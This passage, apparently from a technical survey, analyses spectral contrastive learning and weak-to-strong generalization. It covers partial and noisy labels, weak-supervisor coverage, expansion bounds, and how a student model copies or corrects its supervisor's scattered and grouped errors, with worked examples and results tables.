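Connectivity governs transfer only if it means how well two groups are connected under the functions that the network can compute and that training is likely to find. Two groups with no shared views can act as one group for a convolutional network and as thousands of fragments for a more flexible one. HaoChen and Ma's theorem guarantees only that a good probe exists for the population as a whole, so it doesn't determine the predictions on a target without labels. The example with u and v shows that the network's inductive bias can make those predictions correct, or make every one of them wrong.

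This makes the relevant graph harder to measure in advance, because the restricted eigenvalues depend on the network and the practical way to estimate them is to train one first, as in the CIFAR-10 table above. It also changes how to read Shen and colleagues' connectivity estimates, which come from the errors of a trained ResNet-50. The network's limitations distort them as estimates of shared views, but may make them more useful for predicting which groups a similar network will treat as alike. The experiment with pseudorandom pixels suggests that they could mislead a developer who pretrains a transformer instead.

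## What changes when labels are used while the representation is learned?

The results so far use labels only to train a classifier on top of a finished representation. A developer can also use them earlier, by treating any two examples with the same label as a positive pair. Each pair adds weight to the augmentation graph. This changes Ā and its eigenvectors, so it can also change the representations of unlabeled inputs.

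Sun, Shi and Li (2023), in *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning*, work out the effect when labels cover only some classes. Known classes have some labelled examples, while novel classes appear only in the unlabelled data. The graph's adjacency matrix, before normalization, is a weighted sum

A = η_u A_u + η_l A_l.

A_u contains the usual edge weights from augmentation. For views x and x', the entry of A_l is

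Σ E_i[A(x|x̄)] E_i[A(x'|x̄)],

where the sum is over known classes and E_i averages over the labelled examples of class i. In other words, pick two labelled examples of the same class independently, augment each once, and see how often the result is x and then x'. The developer chooses η_u and η_l. The low-rank argument for the spectral contrastive loss works for this matrix too, so a version of the loss with both kinds of positive pair recovers its leading eigenvectors.

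### Cubes, spheres and cylinders

Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect with six objects: a red and a blue cube, a red and a blue sphere, and two grey cylinders. Cubes are the known class. Augmentation usually leaves a cube or sphere unchanged, but it sometimes changes the shape and keeps the colour (probability τ_c), or changes the colour and keeps the shape (probability τ_s). It never changes both, and a cylinder always stays a cylinder.

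Take τ_c = 0.06 and τ_s = 0.04, and let each cylinder yield either cylinder equally often. Without labels, Ā has two eigenvalues of 1, because the cylinders form a separate group. The next two directions distinguish red from blue and cubes from spheres:

| Direction | Eigenvalue without labels | Eigenvalue with cubes labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Shape | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With k = 3, pretraining without labels keeps colour and drops shape. The red cube and the red sphere then have identical coordinates, so no classifier can tell them apart. The last column shows the result of adding label edges until they make up 40% of all edge weight, as in the paper. These edges mostly join the red cube to the blue cube. A direction that separates red from blue now cuts a heavy edge, so it ranks below the direction that separates shapes. Three coordinates are then enough to separate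 all three kinds of object.

The spheres benefit even though none of them is labeled. The cylinders have no edges to the cubes, so their coordinates stay separate from the rest, as before.

However, a stronger link to the known class is not always better. The proof that shape overtakes colour requires τ_s to be at least 4/9 of τ_c. With τ_c = 0.09 and τ_s = 0.01, colour stays ahead after labelling, by 0.70 to 0.61.

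### Which classes gain from the labels?

The general theorem measures how tightly each class clusters. It divides the squared distances between inputs and their class centres by the squared distances between the class centres and the overall mean, weighted by class size. Lower values are better. For one known class and a small η_l, the improvement is at least proportional to a sum over all classes c, in which each class contributes

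n_c ℓ_c [ℓ_c − 1/N − 2(1 − n_c/N)(S_in − S_out)].

N is the number of views, and n_c is the number in class c. ℓ_c, the probability that augmenting a random labelled example gives a particular view in class c, measures the class's connection to the labelled data. S_in is the average inner product between the representations of two members of the class, and S_out is the same average for a member and a non-member.

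A class contributes nothing if it has no connection to the labelled data, and contributes positively if its connection is strong compared with how well it already clusters by itself. Sun and colleagues give the example of traffic lights as the known class. Labels pull red and green lights together, which may also help group red and green apples. Flowers are less likely to benefit because they have little connection to traffic lights and already cluster well.

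The theorem assumes that all members of a class are equally connected to the labelled data, that a large gap follows the k-th eigenvalue, and that the list of connections lies within the k leading eigenvectors. The example of cubes and spheres violates the last two. Their connections differ by shape, which is the direction that pretraining dropped. So the theorem describes labels that slightly adjust existing coordinates, whereas the labels in the example replace one coordinate with another.

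To test the method on photographs, Sun and colleagues treated half the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as known and labelled half the images in those classes. They pretrained a ResNet-18 without labels, then trained only its last block with the combined loss. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unlabelled images. OpenCon was the best earlier method overall.

| Method | CIFAR-10: known | CIFAR-10: novel | CIFAR-100: known | CIFAR-100: novel |
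|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no labels | 58.3 | 63.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| OpenCon | 89.3 | 91.1 | 69.1 | 47.8 |
| Combined spectral loss | 94.0 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 52.0 |

These results show that the method is competitive, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the SimCLR baseline was also pretrained differently. They don't show whether the more strongly connected novel classes gained more, either. The evidence for that is a plot of 12,500 computer-generated objects, in which the learned features grouped more clearly by shape after half of the cubes were labeled.

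The choice of known class can also determine which novel classes emerge. In an example from *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a model groups mushrooms by their red colour when the labelled class is strawberries, but by their shape when it is umbrellas. *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance* (2023) reports that labels can do harm when the known and novel classes have little in common.

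### What wrong labels do to the edges

Labels from a weak supervisor are sometimes wrong, and then they join examples of different classes. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning*, analyse symmetric noise, where each label is wrong with probability ω and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other r − 1 classes. An edge depends on two labels, so the share of bad edges is larger than the share of bad labels. With ten equally common classes:

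| Wrong labels | Chance that two examples of one class share a label | Chance that two examples of different classes share a label | Label edges between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 30% | 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 8.9% | 80% |

In the matrix, noise multiplies the correct label edges by

φ = (1 − rω/(r − 1))²

and adds the same small weight between every two labelled examples.

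Joint training minimizes (1 − θ) times an unsupervised contrastive loss plus θ times a supervised one. Without labels (θ = 0), the share of misclassified views is at most 4ε/λ_{k+1} + 8ε, as before. If every example has a correct label and θ = 1, the bound becomes 2(1 + ρ)ε_s + 8ε, where ε_s is the error in reading a label from a labelled view and ρ limits how much node weights can differ. With ε = ε_s = 0.01, λ_{k+1} = 0.2 and nearly equal node weights (ρ ≈ 1), the bound falls from 28% to 12%.

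Cui and colleagues conclude that correct labels on only part of the data improve the bound too, but their formula doesn't support this. For partly labelled data, it can be rewritten as

4ε/λ_{k+1} + 2(1 + ρ)ε_s θ/((1 − θ)λ_{k+1}) + 8ε,

which grows with θ. The label graph treats every unlabelled example as a separate class, so giving it more weight breaks the combined graph into more pieces. The case for partial labels therefore rests on experiments, including earlier ones that Cui and colleagues cite.

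For noisy labels on all the data, the bound is always lowest at θ = 0 or θ = 1, so mixing the two losses never gives a better guarantee than using the better one alone. With the numbers above and ten classes, using labels gives the better bound only if fewer than about 4% of them are wrong. The theorem assumes symmetric noise, equally common classes and a single true class for each example. Its bound applies to the best possible linear probe, and the probes in the experiments were trained on correct labels.

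On CIFAR-10, with up to 60% of labels wrong, joint training had only a limited advantage over the better of SimCLR and SupCon, a contrastive method that pairs examples with the same label. The best θ was always close to 0 or 1. Cui and colleagues also pretrained networks on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and adapted them to other tasks with correct labels. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR-10 and the average overlap between predicted and true regions for segmentation, both in percent.

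| Task and pretraining | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without labels | 68.01 | 68.01 | 68.01 | 68.01 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 71.35 | 67.46 | 61.62 | 49.03 |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 70.01 | 66.89 | 63.86 | 55.38 |
| Segmentation, without labels | 36.61 | 36.61 | 36.61 | 36.61 |
| Segmentation, labels only | 49.07 | 47.58 | 46.57 | 42.47 |
| Segmentation, joint | 40.33 | 38.14 | 33.66 | 34.33 |

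As the theory predicts, joint training never beat the better of the other two approaches. But on segmentation, labels that were 80% wrong still gave better results than no labels.

The eigenvectors suggest why the bound is too pessimistic. A uniform weight between all examples affects only the constant direction. The directions that separate the classes are still eigenvectors of the label graph, with eigenvalue φ instead of 1, and all remaining eigenvalues are zero. With ten classes, an encoder that recovered these directions exactly could separate the classes perfectly even if 80% of the labels were wrong.

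Random label errors can average out in a graph that averages over all the labels each example might have received. But in a real dataset, each example has one fixed label, and a flexible network can memorize it. If it does, the training images cluster by their recorded labels, including the wrong ones. Whether random errors average out depends on the network and how long it trains.

### Estimating the edges instead

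A developer who knows how often each class is mislabeled as each other class can correct the edges. In *Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Imprecise Class Labels*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each pair of examples a weight instead of only checking whether their labels match. They prove that, on average, suitable weights reproduce the edges that correct labels would give.

Suppose there are two classes and 20% of labels are wrong. Inverting the 2 × 2 table of error rates gives a weight of 1.89 to pairs of examples with matching labels and −0.89 to pairs with different labels. Two examples of the same class have matching labels 68% of the time, so their average weight is 0.68 × 1.89 − 0.32 × 0.89 = 1. Two examples of different classes have matching labels 32% of the time, so their average weight is 0.

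The correction becomes less stable as label noise increases. With 40% of labels wrong, the weights are 13 and −12, so a few unrepresentative pairs can have a large effect. The error bound of Zhou and colleagues includes one term that grows with the size of these weights and another that grows with mistakes in the estimated error rates.

With correct edges, the bound is of order

ε / [(1 − θ)h_⌊k/2⌋ + θ(1 − 2r/k)]²,

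up to logarithmic factors, where θ is now the share of edge weight that comes from labels and k exceeds 2r. If h_⌊k/2⌋ = 0.1 and k = 4r, setting θ = 0.2 makes the bound about three times smaller. A larger θ improves this term further but increases the two error terms, so the best choice depends on how well the developer can estimate the edges.

On CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, the method reached 61.32% accuracy, compared with 54.50% for the best earlier method and 3.50% for ordinary training. When 40% of labels were changed, each to a similar class, the lead was much smaller (76.31% against 76.11%). Zhou and colleagues also tested partial labels, which give a set of candidate classes that always includes the right one. When each wrong class had a 30% chance of being in the set, accuracy was 69.15%, against 61.35% for the next best method. The experiments compare complete training methods,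 so the edges may not account for the whole difference.

A single table of error rates works only if errors depend only on the input's class. When they also depend on other features of the input, Zhou and colleagues use the model's predictions to estimate the true labels, and those predictions may repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

### Fine-tuning on weak labels

Fine-tuning all of a student's weights on weak labels can change the representation. When only a probe is trained, the representation stays fixed, and errors in the labels can only make the probe use it badly. The augmentation graph suggests what should happen under fine-tuning, but this is an inference, because none of these studies fine-tuned a pretrained model on a weaker model's labels, and the theorems don't cover cross-entropy, the loss normally used for fine-tuning.

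If the weak supervisor's errors are random, their edges follow no consistent pattern, and fine-tuning should do little harm until the student starts to memorize individual labels. Systematic errors are more dangerous because their edges reinforce each other. Suppose a weak supervisor labels by colour, calling both red objects cubes and abstaining on everything else. If its label edges again make up 40% of the weight, colour's lead over shape grows from 0.08 (0.85 against 0.77) to 0.15 (0.81 against 0.66).

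Training with the weak labels harms even a representation with room for both directions. With k = 4, pretraining alone separates the red cube from the red sphere as clearly as it separates the blue cube from the blue sphere. After training with the weak labels, the red objects are only about an eighteenth as far apart as the blue ones. The representation has lost most of its ability to distinguish the two objects that the supervisor confused, so a few correct labels would now do less to fix the error.

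Freezing the pretrained weights would prevent this but also lose the improvement that correct labels brought to the spheres. The better choice should depend on whether the weak supervisor's errors follow a pattern the student can represent.

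## Can a student classify inputs that its weak supervisor left unlabelled?

A linear probe on a frozen pretrained representation can classify most of the inputs its supervisor skipped, even if the supervisor labels only a few percent of the data. Lang and colleagues demonstrated this with their two-word sentiment rule and proved a bound on the student's error. The random-walk formula from the spectral theory gives a second explanation and also predicts a case in which the student misclassifies an entire uncovered group.

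### A rule that covers 6% of film reviews

Lang and colleagues used 50,000 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative, split evenly between training and testing. The rule labels a review by which of the words "incredible" and "horrible" occurs more often in it, and leaves 94% of the reviews unlabelled.

They trained two students on the covered reviews, both linear classifiers. One used word counts, and the other used SentenceBERT embeddings, which come from a language model fine-tuned with a contrastive loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, by true class.

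| | Covered, negative | Covered, positive | Uncovered, negative | Uncovered, positive | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | – | – | – |
| Word counts | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| SentenceBERT | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The word-count student failed in the way described earlier, matching the rule on covered reviews and calling every uncovered review negative. The same kind of student reached 84.9% when trained on true labels for all the reviews, so word counts contain the necessary information, but training on the weak labels didn't teach the student to use it. The SentenceBERT student reached 89.4% with true labels, less than eight points above its result when trained on the rule's labels.

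Earlier theories of weak supervision can't explain that result. Lang and colleagues show that a bound by Fu and colleagues counts every input the supervisor left unlabelled as an error, so it can't fall below 94% here. Another bound, by Wei and colleagues, applies only if the supervisor labels at least two-thirds of the inputs.

### The expansion argument

Suppose a student misclassifies 20% of the uncovered positive reviews. Many of the misclassified reviews will have paraphrases that contain "incredible", which the rule labels correctly. If the student gives a review and its paraphrase the same label, it misclassifies the paraphrase too and disagrees with the weak label. A student that agrees with nearly all the weak labels therefore can't make many such mistakes. The word-count student is an exception because its prediction can change when a paraphrase drops a single word.

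The proof treats each class separately. Every input has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and a student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same label. A set U of uncovered inputs expands by a factor c if the share of correctly labelled covered inputs that have a neighbour in U is at least c times U's share of the uncovered inputs. With c = 0.75, mistakes on 20% of the uncovered reviews would have neighbours among at least 15% of the correctly labelled covered reviews. The theorem requires expansion only for sets that some student of the given type could get wrong and that exceed a minimum share q.

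Let ω be the share of a class's weak labels that are wrong, and let d be the share of the class's covered inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak label. If a robust student misclassifies a share m of the uncovered inputs, it must disagree with the weak labels on at least c(1 − ω)m of the covered ones. This can't exceed d, so

m ≤ d/(c(1 − ω)),

unless m is already below q.

This bound counts all disagreement against the student, but a student that corrects a wrong weak label also disagrees with it. Lang and colleagues tighten the bound by assuming a second kind of expansion, from uncovered inputs that the student gets right to covered inputs with wrong labels. If c_good is the factor for the first kind and c_bad the factor for the second, then

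d ≥ c_good(1 − ω)m + c_bad ω(1 − m),

and therefore, as long as the denominator is positive,

m ≤ (d − c_bad ω)/(c_good − (c_good + c_bad)ω).

The best case is co-training, an older setting in which the supervisor uses one part of each input, the student uses another, and the two parts are independent within each class. Both factors are then 1, and a student that disagrees with the weak labels exactly as often as they are wrong makes no mistakes on the inputs the supervisor left unlabelled.

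### Measuring expansion with paraphrases

To estimate the two factors, Lang and colleagues used a paraphrase model to rewrite covered reviews without either keyword, and a classifier trained on true labels to filter out rewrites that changed the sentiment. They then trained the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, and checked how often the rewrites were among the uncovered reviews that each student classified incorrectly or correctly. They used the lowest ratio from the five runs as the estimate.

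| Class | Wrong weak labels (ω) | Disagreement (d) | c_good | c_bad | Bound on uncovered error | Highest measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.16 | 0.98 | 37% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 33% | 29% |

Both bounds are better than guessing, and the one for positive reviews is close to the measured error. Both depend on the second kind of expansion. With the same numbers, the simpler formula gives bounds of 84% and 58%.

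The bound for negative reviews is very sensitive to small changes, because its denominator is only about 0.03. One more percentage point of disagreement would raise the bound by almost 30 points. The calculation also assumes that the student is robust everywhere. If it weren't robust on 1% of the uncovered negative reviews, the bound would rise by about four points, and above roughly 2% the theorem would no longer apply.

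The expansion estimates could be too low because the rewriting procedure finds only some of a review's neighbours. They could also be too high because they use the lowest value from only five students, and training might have produced another student with a lower value. Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be estimated from a finite sample, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, but finding the worst set exactly may still take too much computation.

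### Students that are robust only on average

Real students sometimes change their answer when a text is paraphrased, so Lang and colleagues extend the theorem to students that are consistent on most neighbours. A student counts as robust at an input if it gives a different label to at most a share z of the input's neighbours. If a student gives different labels to a random input and one of its neighbours, chosen at random, 1% of the time, then with z = 10% it is robust on at least 90% of inputs.

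In return, the theorem requires a stronger form of expansion. The set U must still reach enough covered inputs after the removal of any edges that make up a share z of its edge weight. This is hard to satisfy when coverage is low. Suppose 3% of U's edge weight leads to correctly labelled covered inputs. Then z has to be below 3%, because otherwise all of those edges could be removed and the expansion would be zero. To guarantee that the student fails the test on at most a tenth of inputs, its average inconsistency would have to be below 0.3%. Lang and colleagues measured only ordinary expansion, so their experiment doesn't show whether a real student comes close to meeting this requirement.

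### Weak labels in the random-walk formula

With weak labels in the class sums b_j, preconditioned feature averaging gives class j a score for an input x of approximately

(1/W) × P(a walk from x is at a covered input with weak label j after t steps),

where W is the total weight of the covered inputs. This is an inference from the formula of HaoChen and colleagues, whose theorems assume that the source labels are correct.

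Under this formula, the student classifies a review with neither keyword as positive if a walk from it is more likely to end at an "incredible" review than at a "horrible" one. The walk can pass through other uncovered reviews, so the review doesn't need a direct paraphrase that contains a keyword. If a covered review has the wrong label, the probability that the walk ends there counts toward the wrong class.

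If no walk from x reaches a covered input, every class has a score of zero. A real representation only approximates the graph, so the scores would be small numbers whose order is arbitrary. A developer could detect many such inputs without true labels by adding up each input's scores. The total is 1/W times the probability that the walk ends at a covered input, so a very low total means that the weak labels provide little information about that input. A high total does not guarantee a correct prediction, since the walk may lead to the wrong class.

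### When the supervisor covers one class more than another

A weak supervisor may find one class much easier to recognize than another. In the earlier graph of dog and cat photos and sketches, one step from a cat sketch leads to a cat photo with probability 0.06 and to a dog photo with probability 0.005. Suppose that the supervisor labels 90% of dog photos, 5% of cat photos and no sketches. All its labels are correct, and it covers a random selection within each class. Leaving out the factor 1/W, the scores for a cat sketch after one step are

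- cat: 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003
- dog: 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.0045

The student therefore calls every cat sketch a dog, even though the right link is 12 times as strong as the wrong one. Accuracy on the covered photos doesn't reveal this error, because the student still gets cat photos right. A cat photo scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for cat and 0.035 × 0.90 = 0.0315 for dog.

Taking more steps reduces the errors from missing eigenvalues but makes predictions depend more on how many labels each class has. After seven steps, the chances of being at a cat photo and a dog photo are 0.238 and 0.073, a ratio of about 3. One class can therefore have only about three times the coverage of the other before predictions go wrong, compared with up to 12 times after one step.

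Dividing each b_j by the share of weak labels that name class j fixes this by turning the sum into an average. The scores for the cat sketch then return to the ratio of 0.06 to 0.005. This correction requires only a count of the weak labels. It won't help if coverage is also uneven within a class, for example if the supervisor recognizes only one breed of cat and that breed has few links to the sketches.

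In the film-review experiment, the SentenceBERT student was 11 points more accurate on uncovered negative reviews than on uncovered positive ones. Uneven coverage may have contributed to this gap, since the rule labelled roughly twice as many reviews negative as positive. But the positive class also had many more wrong labels, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each factor contributed.

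### Where the two theories differ

Lang and colleagues' theorem covers any student that fits the weak labels and is robust, including a fully fine-tuned one. It doesn't explain why a pretrained student would be robust, but the spectral theory suggests a reason. The leading eigenvectors change little across heavy edges, so a probe that uses them with small weights will usually give neighbours the same label. However, that theory assumes a frozen representation that minimizes a particular loss, and for text, nobody knows exactly which graph the representation reflects.

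The theories also make different assumptions about the data. The expansion theory counts only direct neighbours and requires the links from uncovered inputs to correctly labelled ones to outweigh the student's inconsistency. The spectral theory counts longer routes as well, and compares links to the right class with links to the wrong class.

In the graph of dogs and cats, 6% of a cat sketch's edge weight goes to cat photos and 4% goes to dogs, so even a perfect classifier gives different labels to the two ends of that 4%. If the supervisor labels all the photos correctly, any z from 4% up to just below 6% satisfies the average-case theorem's requirements. If it labels only 5% of the cat photos, the sketch's edge weight to labelled cat photos falls to 0.3%, and no value of z works. Feature averaging with the correction for class counts still classifies every sketch correctly.

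That comparison favours the spectral theory, because the graph is perfectly symmetric and the calculation uses exact walk probabilities. Lang and colleagues also leave the definition of a neighbour open, so a different choice might strengthen the links to the covered inputs.

Without true labels, a developer can measure how often the student disagrees with the weak labels overall and how often paraphrasing changes its answers. The developer can also use the spectral theory to estimate the leading eigenvalues and each input's total score. As with the swapped photos earlier, none of these measurements can show whether the uncovered inputs connect to the right class. The expansion factors need true labels because they depend on which inputs the student gets wrong, and the disagreement d in the bound needs them because it is specific to a true class.

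### Inputs with both easy and hard features

Both theories depend on inputs that link what the supervisor can label to what it can't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes these inputs by their features. Both the supervisor and the student can use easy features, but only the student can use hard ones. Some inputs have only one kind of feature, and those with both are called overlap points. The supervisor labels overlap points accurately from their easy features, and the student can use those labels to learn the hard features. It can then classify inputs that have only hard features.

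A review that calls a film incredible and adds that the writer has already seen it three times would be an overlap point. A student could learn from it that repeat viewings suggest a positive review. In this setting, the weak model labels every input instead of abstaining, but its labels for hard-only inputs are so unreliable that they carry little information.

Shin and colleagues find overlap points without using true labels. They set aside the inputs on which the weak model has low confidence, which they take to be hard-only. Among the rest, they count an input as an overlap point if its representation is close to that of some hard-only input. They set both cut-offs where an algorithm detects an abrupt change in the sorted scores.

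They then varied the share of overlap points in the student's training data. On 19 language datasets, the supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a linear probe on a model with 8 billion. On nine others, the supervisor combined several hand-written rules or similar weak sources. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap points. It could fall below the supervisor's when there were too few of these points, but came close to that of a student trained on true labels when there were enough.

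Part of this gain could have come from cleaner labels, since the added overlap points replaced hard-only points, whose labels were unreliable. Shin and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment on artificial data, in which they kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only points and added overlap points five at a time. Most of the improvement over the supervisor was on hard-only test points, where the supervisor was only guessing. The student must have learned the hard features from the overlap points, since the easy-only points contained none.

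This suggests that developers should collect more data from sources rich in overlap points. Shin and colleagues tested an algorithm that estimates each source's share of overlap points as it samples. When one source had 90% overlap points and the other had 10%, the algorithm produced better students than random sampling on some datasets. They don't expect it to help where overlap points are rare or hard to detect.

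### Spreading one label per class

Coverage can be far below 6%. David and Weinshall (2026), in *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model*, studied image datasets with one to four labels per class. Their method, VAST, connects each image to its nearest neighbours in a frozen representation, using the smallest number of neighbours that joins the whole dataset into one connected graph. For CIFAR-100 with BYOL features, that number was 13.

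Each labelled image first passes evidence for its class to its neighbours, with more weight for closer ones. Images beyond those neighbourhoods start with no information. In later rounds, any image with a most likely class passes its evidence on to neighbours whose most likely class is still below 75%. The process stops when no new image reaches 75% in a round, usually after 10 to 30 rounds. A classifier then trains on the resulting class probabilities, leaving out the least certain images.

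With one label for each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, accuracy using the same BYOL features was:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the labels alone | 29.4 |
| Label of the nearest labelled image | 31.0 |
| Classifier that also trains on its own confident predictions | 30.4 |
| VAST without the later rounds | 30.5 |
| VAST without the later rounds, retuned | 34.9 |
| VAST | 39.2 |

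The later rounds add at least four points, which is evidence that links through unlabelled images help beyond what direct neighbours provide. But more spreading isn't always better. The classic label propagation of Zhu and colleagues, in which a walk continues until it reaches a label, scored only 29.4%. David and Weinshall explain that with so few labels, the scores it gives become nearly the same for every input.

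These labels were easier to learn from than a weak supervisor's would be. They were all correct, each class had the same number, and David and Weinshall chose them at random within each class. Labels from a keyword rule have none of these properties.

The representation mattered far more than the method. With one label per class, David and Weinshall got 28.9% accuracy with SimCLR features and 70.1% with DINOv2, which had been pretrained on 142 million other images. Copying the label of the nearest labelled image gave 58.4% with DINOv2, well above VAST's result with any other representation. The best competing label-spreading method with DINOv2 came within 0.3 points of VAST.

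## Which of the supervisor's errors does the student correct, and which does it spread?

A student tends to correct weak labels that are wrong at random, but to copy and spread errors that cover a whole connected group. To set aside abstention and uneven coverage, suppose the supervisor labels every source input and the only problem is that some labels are wrong.

### Splitting the weak labels

We code class 1 as +1 and class 2 as −1, and write the weak labels as y + e, where y is the list of true labels and e is the list of errors. An entry of e is 0 where the weak label is right and −2 where the supervisor labels a class-1 input as class 2. Preconditioned feature averaging and least-squares regression are both linear in the labels, so a student's score for an input is the sum of the scores it would produce from y and e separately. We can therefore follow the errors on their own.

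A student that uses only the k leading eigenvectors can reproduce only the part of e that lies in their span. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a random 30% of class 1, and class 1 is one tight group in which the leading eigenvectors barely vary. The average of e over the class is −0.6, and the student reproduces this constant part. The rest of e varies randomly from one input to the next, so the student filters it out. The average square of e is 1.2, of which the constant part contributes 0.36, so the student removes 70% of the error. The constant part lowers the score of class 1 from 1 to 0.4, which still has the right sign. With a share ω of random errors, the score is 1 − 2ω, so in this idealized case the student classifies all of class 1 correctly as long as fewer than half of its labels are wrong.

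Now suppose the wrong labels fill a connected subgroup of class 1, such as one breed of dog. Let u be the list of errors with each entry multiplied by √w(x). By the identity for the Laplacian, uᵀLu divided by uᵀu is exactly the conductance of the subgroup. The argument behind HaoChen and colleagues' 2021 theorem then gives

share of the error outside the space ≤ conductance / λ_{k+1}.

If 1% of the subgroup's edge weight leaves it and λ_{k+1} is 1/3, at most 3% of the error lies outside the span of the first k eigenvectors. The student therefore learns almost all of the error and labels the whole subgroup class 2. If the supervisor instead mislabels a random 30% of the class, about 70% of the mislabeled inputs' edge weight leads to inputs with correct labels, so the bound doesn't limit how much of the error the student can filter out.

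### The same error rate, scattered and grouped

The graph also shows how errors reach the target. Take a target input from class 1 that sends 0.06 of its edge weight to source class 1 and 0.005 to source class 2. The supervisor has mislabelled 30% of source class 1 as class 2, and the student uses feature averaging with one step. Leaving out the factor 1/W, the scores are:

| Where the errors are | Link to mislabelled class 1 | Link to correctly labelled class 1 | Link to class 2 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
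|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| In one subgroup, close to this input | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.055 |

The student classifies the input in the table correctly when the errors are scattered and wrongly when they are grouped. The prediction fails once more than about 46% of the input's links to class 1 lead to mislabelled inputs. With scattered errors, this share is near 30% for every target input. With grouped errors, it varies between inputs and is 83% for the one in the table. Another input that connects only to the correctly labelled part of class 1 would score 0.06 against 0.005, a wider margin than with scattered errors. The number of target inputs the student gets wrong therefore depends on how many connect mainly to the mislabelled subgroup, not just on the 30% error rate.

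Scattered errors cancel only if an input is linked to many labelled ones. If the 0.06 comes from five equally strong links, there is a 16% chance that at least three lead to wrong labels and the student fails. With 25 links, the chance is about 4%, and with 100 it is below 0.1%.

Longer walks average over more labels, so they can correct even grouped errors. Suppose the mislabelled subgroup is 30% of source class 1, a walk inside it has a 7% chance of leaving at each step, and crossings into class 2 are rare enough to ignore. A walk that starts in the subgroup is there after t steps with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^t. This falls below one half at t = 12, and the correct labels in the rest of the class then outweigh the wrong ones. If the chance of leaving is 0.7% instead, this takes 125 steps, by which time many walks may have crossed into class 2. Keeping too few eigenvectors to distinguish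 the subgroup has a similar effect. But the same averaging would also override a supervisor's correct labels for a small, unusual group, so neither method is safe without knowing whether the group's labels are wrong.

Grouped errors are also harder to find. A developer can find many scattered errors by checking where the student disagrees with the supervisor, but this check misses any grouped error the student has learned, because the two then agree.

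### Errors that the student has no features for

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student outperforms the weaker model that labelled its training data. In a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model did nearly 20% better than its supervisor. Most theories of this effect describe each model by the spectrum of its features, meaning how much its representation varies in each direction, and don't use a graph of inputs.

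The graph and the spectrum give the same description of a representation that minimizes the spectral contrastive loss, because the variation along the i-th direction is the eigenvalue 1 − λ_i of Ā. For any other model, researchers can measure the spectrum without knowing the graph. But the spectrum only gives an average error over all inputs, while the graph also shows which inputs the student will get wrong.

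Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a decomposition much like the one above. Their supervisor is a linear model on its own frozen representation, trained on true labels. The student is a linear model on a different representation, trained on the supervisor's outputs for a second set of n inputs. Let P_weak be the matrix that turns a list of labels into the part that the supervisor's main features can reproduce, and P_strong the same for the student. The supervisor's error is then (I − P_weak)y, up to its sign. The mean squared difference between this student and one trained on true labels is

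‖P_strong(I − P_weak)y‖² / n,

apart from a remainder that vanishes as the datasets grow. The student loses accuracy only through errors that the supervisor could not avoid and the student's own features can express.

Both matrices shrink directions gradually instead of cutting them off. With spectral features and a penalty β on large weights, P_strong multiplies the i-th eigenvector by (1 − λ_i)/(1 − λ_i + β). At β = 0.1, a direction with 1 − λ_i = 0.9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with 1 − λ_i = 0.01 keeps 9%.

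In their worked example, the label y is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor receives y mixed with noise and has a mean squared error of 0.4, of which 0.24 comes from the noise and 0.16 from predictions that are too close to zero. The student has a clean feature for y and none for the noise, so only the 0.16 remains on new inputs. Its predictions are 0.6 times the true value, so they always have the right sign, much as random errors shrank the score of class 1 without reversing it.

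This student also has many weak, random features, which let it fit the supervisor's labels, including the errors, almost perfectly on the training inputs. Those features are unrelated from one input to the next, so they hardly affect predictions on new inputs, where the student is still more accurate than its supervisor. In the expansion theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, by contrast, the student corrects weak labels by disagreeing with them on the training data.

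A developer can't compute the formula without y, but can compute the largest value it could take for labels of a given size, which depends only on P_strong(I − P_weak). Xue and colleagues tested whether this number predicts the student's error when the student stays the same and the supervisor varies:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three properties of molecules | Linear layer |
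| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

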